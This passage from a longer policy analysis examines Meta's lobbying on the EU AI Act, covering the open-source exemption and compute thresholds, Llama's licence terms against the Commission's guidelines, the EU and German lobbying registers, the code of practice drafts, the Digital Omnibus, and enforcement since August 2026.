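When Meta wrote to the governments in September 2023, its largest open model was well below the threshold above which the exemption no longer applies. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, eleven days after the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The largest version could not have qualified for the exemption under any licence unless Meta persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

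Meta might now be able to argue that Llama 3.1 405B does not have high-impact capabilities. The AI Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model from 2024 is far behind those of late 2026. If the Commission agreed, Llama 3.1 405B would move to the basic tier, and whether the open-source exemption applied would then depend on Meta's licence.

The Llama 4 models of April 2025 show another weakness of the threshold. Scout and Maverick use only 17 billion of their parameters on any one token. Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations, both under the threshold. But Maverick also learned from Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta had not released, through a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines leave the training of the larger "parent" model out of the count.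 A developer can thus use an enormous amount of computing power to train a model it keeps, transfer some of what that model learned to a smaller one, and release the smaller one, which the law presumes to be less risky. The Commission could still designate such a model individually.

The guidelines are also lenient towards people who modify models. A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than almost anyone uses for fine-tuning. The outside developers on whom Meta's argument relied can therefore repair a model without taking on its provider's duties. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute, so someone who does this will normally stay below the threshold too.

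### Llama's licence

Article 53(2) requires a free and open-source licence, but the Act doesn't list approved licences. Iana Kazeeva, of the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, criticised the Act for exempting open-source systems without defining them precisely. This gap was useful to Meta, whose Llama licence was nearly open source.

Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, relayed the theory that Meta insisted on calling Llama open source because the Act has special rules for open-source models and doesn't require them to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, when the Parliament's text denied foundation models an open-source exemption. But it could be one reason Meta kept using the term.

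In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to close the gap. They included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and Axel Voss. In their letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they complained that Meta banned the use of Llama to train other AI systems and forced anyone who built a highly successful system on it to negotiate a special licence. They also wanted the Commission to refuse open-source status to developers who withheld information about their training data.

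The letter was somewhat unfair to Meta on both terms of the licence. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it dropped the ban on using Llama to train other models, and since then it had only required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. A company needs the special licence only if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version it wants to use, so a startup that grows past that threshold later can keep using that version. The clause targets a few companies that were already that large, namely Meta's main competitors.

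Three months later the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which gave examples of terms that disqualify a licence. One is a requirement for extra licensing above a certain number of monthly users. The Commission didn't mention Llama, but this example closely matches Meta's clause.

| Llama's terms | The Commission's guidelines | Likely result |
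|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | A user threshold disqualifies the licence | Fails |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 may not be used to improve other language models | Only limited conditions, such as attribution, may restrict use | Fails |
| From Llama 3.1, models trained with Llama must carry its name | Attribution is allowed | Probably passes |
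| No use for weapons, crime and other listed purposes | Safety limits are allowed if proportionate and non-discriminatory | Depends on the purpose |
| No licence to the multimodal Llama 3.2 models or Llama 4 for developers based in the EU | Anyone interested must have access | Fails |

The bar on European developers is the oddest of these terms. The exemption exists partly because open models offer growth opportunities to the EU economy, yet Meta withheld these models from the European companies meant to benefit. The bar also may not free Meta from the Act. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid being the provider if it unequivocally excludes the EU market, including the use of its model in products meant for that market. But Meta's terms let people in the EU use products that contain the models, so a US company could sell an app built on Llama 4 there, and Meta would probably still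 be the model's provider.

Meta's download form could also weaken Llama's claim to the exemption. The form collects details such as a name and date of birth, and the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless it serves only the model's security.

The Commission gave the 31 members half of what they wanted. It took a strict view of licences but didn't make developers publish their training data, beyond the summary the Act already requires. A model can therefore qualify as open source under the AI Act even if nobody outside the company can trace its faults to the data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

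If the Court agreed with the Commission, Meta would lose the exemption for all the Llama versions above, including those far below the compute threshold. The added burden would be modest. Meta would have to write documentation, much of which it already publishes in some form, and appoint a representative in the EU, where it has had a large office in Dublin for years. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also don't have to comply until 2 August 2027.

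The exemption may matter less to Meta's later models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The exemption covers only models whose weights are public, and Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark model when it launched in April 2026.

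## Lobbying records and the question of influence

Several of Meta's requests ended up in the Act in some form, but this doesn't show that Meta's lobbying caused their inclusion. Its critics usually point to how much it spends on lobbying and how often it meets officials. Both are partly on record, since companies declare their spending in public registers and officials publish some of their meetings. Influence is much harder to establish, because that requires showing that the law would have been different without Meta's lobbying. The best evidence would be a draft that changed soon after Meta asked, or an official's account of why it changed, though even then others may have asked for the same thing.

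### Meta's register entry for 2023

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of lobbying organisations. Each organisation declares what it spends, how many people lobby for it, which laws it tracks and which consultancies it hires. Meta declared spending of between €9 million and €9,999,999 in its entry for 2023, according to LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the entries alongside the European Commission's lists of meetings.

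It also declared 41 lobbyists, most of them part-time. Ten spent all their working time on lobbying, three spent 75%, four spent 50%, twelve spent 25% and twelve spent 10%:

(10 × 1) + (3 × 0.75) + (4 × 0.5) + (12 × 0.25) + (12 × 0.1) = 18.45

That is equivalent to 18.45 full-time staff. The staff figures are from Meta's 2022 fiscal year, so they are older than the spending figure, and they exclude anyone who spent 5% of their time or less on lobbying.

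Meta also paid 14 outside firms, mostly consultancies. It reported each payment as a range, and the ranges add up to between €1.17 million and €1.86 million. Trilligent received the most, at least €400,000, and Flint Europe and Fourtold received at least €200,000 each.

LobbyFacts lists 20 meetings in 2023 between Meta and commissioners, their cabinets (a commissioner's personal staff) or the Commission's directors-general. Six of them had AI as a declared subject:

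| Date in 2023 | Who met Meta | Declared subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Cabinet of Thierry Breton, internal market commissioner | Digital Markets Act, AI |
| 7 June | Cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president for digital policy | Digital Markets Act, AI |
| 23 June | Thierry Breton, in San Francisco | Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act, AI |
| 23 October | Věra Jourová, vice-president for values and transparency | Disinformation, political advertising, AI |
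| 30 November | Cabinet of Ursula von der Leyen, Commission president | AI |
| 1 December | Cabinet of Věra Jourová | AI Act |

The first two meetings took place about a week before the Parliament voted on its position, and the last two less than a week before the final round of the trilogue. The dates suggest that Meta was trying to affect those decisions, as any lobbyist would. The list doesn't record what Meta asked for or how the officials replied.

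### What the register leaves out

The €9 million or more that Meta spent on lobbying covered dozens of laws and policies, including the AI Act and rules on batteries, radio frequencies, child protection and PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. Meta didn't have to break down the total by law or policy, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on the AI Act.

The Commission doesn't routinely publish its lower-level officials' meetings with lobbyists. This gap in the list of meetings may matter more, because these officials do much of the detailed work on a law.

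The register also leaves out lobbying in national capitals, although Meta sent its 134-page document to national governments. Germany has its own register for lobbying of its parliament and federal government. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), Meta's Irish company declared spending between €1,280,001 and €1,290,000 in 2022, and between one and ten staff. The entry refers readers to a separate entry by Facebook Deutschland for a description of the work, and the long list of subjects there includes AI. The German and EU figures cover different years and may overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together. Still, the amount declared in Germany alone is more than a tenth of what Meta declared in Brussels.

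Meta's declared lobbying spending has changed little since 2023. In *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, Kroet reports that Meta spent the most of any technology company in 2025, at €10 million, while Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each. Kroet says Meta's spending rose by €2 million in two years, but the comparison probably uses an older declaration, since Meta had already declared at least €9 million for 2023. Euronews, which published the article, asked Meta for comment and printed no reply.

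*Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the figure for 2026 was again €10 million, ahead of Amazon's €9 million. Meta's figure was 135% higher than in 2020, which implies about €4.3 million that year. Most of the growth therefore came before the end of 2023, while the EU was also negotiating its laws on online platforms and digital markets.

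### Who met the lawmakers

In a November 2023 study, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure lobbyists' access to EU lawmakers. For the Parliament, it used data on MEPs' declared meetings that the Parltrack project collected on 12 October. It counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned the subject in any language, then sorted the lobbyists into categories such as industry, civil society and academia.

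MEPs had declared 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings on AI were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

These counts are good evidence of unequal access, though they exclude undeclared meetings and give a short call the same weight as a long discussion. They also group all of industry together, although small firms and model developers disagreed about the rules for foundation models.

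The lobbying records are weaker evidence about Meta in particular. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with MEPs. Google also had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their cabinets, whereas LobbyFacts shows four for Meta by the end of October. Meta's document is a better sign of its effort. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that only an organisation with a lot of money and full-time lobbyists could produce such a document, and that rights groups struggle to compete. This seems right, but the document only shows what Meta had the resources to ask for, and governments could still ignore it.

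### Whether Big Tech "largely succeeded"

During the November deadlock, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Big Tech had "largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements" for foundation models, though it acknowledged that the issue was still under discussion. The December deal kept binding duties for models, so the claim was at best premature as a description of the final law.

The group made a narrower, better-supported claim in a 2025 report, writing that negotiators had "severely watered down" most of the binding duties. This is fair for testing and risk assessment, but not for copyright, where the negotiators added a duty.

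The group also argued that lobbying had already weakened the Parliament's position. In March 2023 the lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. MEPs declared 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month. By June the Parliament had replaced this proposal with Article 28b.

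Lobbying may well have contributed to this. But Axel Voss objected at the time that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk, a problem an MEP could see without a lobbyist's help. The replacement, Article 28b, also put duties directly on model developers, which Meta opposed, so Big Tech probably didn't control the result.

National industrial policy is the main rival explanation for the events of November. France and Germany had Mistral and Aleph Alpha to protect, and more power in the Council than any company. Corporate Europe Observatory documented this itself and called the governments' support for Big Tech's positions somewhat unexpected. It stressed that Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google, and that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in Mistral. These links may explain the shared views, but Mistral also competed with Meta. Mistral released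 open-weight models too, so France had a reason to want an exemption for such models whether or not Meta asked for one.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that European firms could catch up and expected them to build applications on American models instead. If he was right, the French position helped American companies more than French ones, though this would not mean that American companies caused France to take it.

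The US government also pressed the EU, sending European policymakers suggested edits in August 2023. Under one of them, the experts checking foundation models would need only be "sufficiently" independent.

A lobbyist's request can also match the law because the lobbyist followed the negotiators. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft told governments that the Act should focus on the most capable models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the press didn't report the negotiators' plan for tiers until 17 October, so Microsoft seems to have had inside information. This is strong evidence of access but poor evidence of influence, because Microsoft adapted its request to a plan that already existed.

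No comparable set of dated documents is public for Meta. If Meta influenced the Act, it most likely did so on the exemption for open models, since Google and Microsoft had little interest in it. But Hugging Face, GitHub and other open-source organisations had asked for lighter rules two months before Meta's document, and they made a better case. Meta may have strengthened a request that was already popular. Corporate Europe Observatory's study doesn't include a reply from Meta.

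### Trade associations and allies

Meta also lobbied through other organisations. Its register entry names about 60 it belonged to or sponsored in 2023. They include the trade associations DigitalEurope, CCIA, Dot Europe and BusinessEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, and think tanks such as Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). The records don't count an association's meetings as Meta's, so the count of six meetings on AI understates its reach. The American Chamber of Commerce alone met MEPs seven times in March 2023.

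But belonging to an association doesn't give Meta control of it. Google and Microsoft belong to many of the same associations, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group on Meta's list, later criticised plans to delay part of the AI Act.

In June 2023, an open letter on behalf of 150 European companies attacked the Parliament's text. It warned that foundation models would be heavily regulated and that developers and users would face disproportionate costs and legal risks. Cédric O of Mistral initiated the letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capital investor. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say in its account whether anyone from Meta signed. A signature would have shown that Meta agreed with the letter, but Meta's own document already makes that clear.

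In early December 2023, days before the deal on the AI Act, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research organisations that promotes open AI. The timing was useful for publicity, but the launch can't explain how an open-source exemption entered the negotiations, because the Council presidency had already asked governments about one on 28 November.

### The code of practice

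The code of practice offers a second test of Meta's influence, because several drafts are available to compare. The Commission appointed 13 experts, who began writing it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes.

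The two groups found that model developers had privileged access to the process. Meta and other developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Some 350 other organisations could not, and in the larger meetings they submitted questions through an online tool and voted on which ones to put to the chairs. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the process as a whole, but developers had the advantage of meeting the chairs separately.

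The groups also found possible conflicts of interest among the consultants who supported the AI Office. One consultant, CEPS, had Meta, Google and Microsoft as paying members. Sources told the groups that the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could at most have affected what the drafters saw.

The Commission rejected the main charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The separate workshops make the claim of equal opportunity hard to accept.

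Between the second and third drafts, the text moved towards the companies' position. Instead of carrying out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of risks they might consider. Google and Microsoft had asked for this last change in identical words.

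Specific requests came shortly before matching changes, which is much better evidence of influence than the number of meetings. The companies also had leverage over the code that they lacked over the Act, since a voluntary code has little effect if the main developers refuse to sign. But other pressures pushed in the same direction. The Commission had promised to cut regulation, and the US government criticised the code in a letter. The published evidence is also stronger for Google and Microsoft than for Meta, because the quotations from Meta's paper are too general to match with particular edits.

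The drafters gave way on some points but later tightened the code on piracy. The third draft did not cover the downloading of pirated books, according to Open Future, as cited in the groups' report. This mattered to Meta, which had used LibGen, a database of pirated books, to train Llama 3. The final code rules out pirated material.

When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, Joel Kaplan complained of legal uncertainties for model developers and of overreach. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes him as saying that this would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and reports his concern that it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the Act. OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, so at least one of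 the European firms that the governments had wanted to protect found it acceptable.

Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the changes to the drafts didn't give it enough of what it wanted. Meta must still comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and may face closer scrutiny.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and other digital rules. Meta had asked the EU to go further and "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the AI Act while lawmakers reformed it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026).

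Meta got a delay for only part of the law. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which Meta had fought since 2023, were not delayed, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule. The result is closer to DigitalEurope's request to delay the rules for high-risk systems until at least a year after the relevant technical standards were ready.

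In this report, the groups print the proposed amendments next to the lobbying papers. The comparison reveals detailed similarities, but these do not always trace back to the companies that benefit. On automated decision-making, the groups concluded that lobbying by insurers had been the main deciding factor, although technology companies would also profit.

Meta has also sought new allies in the Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings since the 2024 elections between Meta and MEPs from three groups that they class as far right, compared with one in the entire previous term. The Omnibus was a priority in these meetings.

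Official records occasionally show what Meta said. EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) summarises a conversation with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. Meta welcomed the Omnibus and supported further simplification of EU digital law. In response, the Supervisor pointed to a formal opinion on the package that the EU's data protection authorities had issued in February. Similar minutes for the six meetings in 2023 would be far more informative than their subject lines.

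### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

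It is not publicly known whether Meta received a Commission request to detail its safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received one, but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately respond when asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

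Whether Meta received a request does not show whether it broke the law. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

Meta's newest models make the question more pressing. In September 2026, the company had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October it released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, again without announcing a decision. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) states that the choice determines Meta's obligations under the Act. The choice probably matters less than that, because Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude, and a model that capable is likely to fall into the systemic-risk tier, where the open-source exemption doesn't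 apply. Meta would then have to show the AI Office that it meets that tier's duties without relying on the code of practice.
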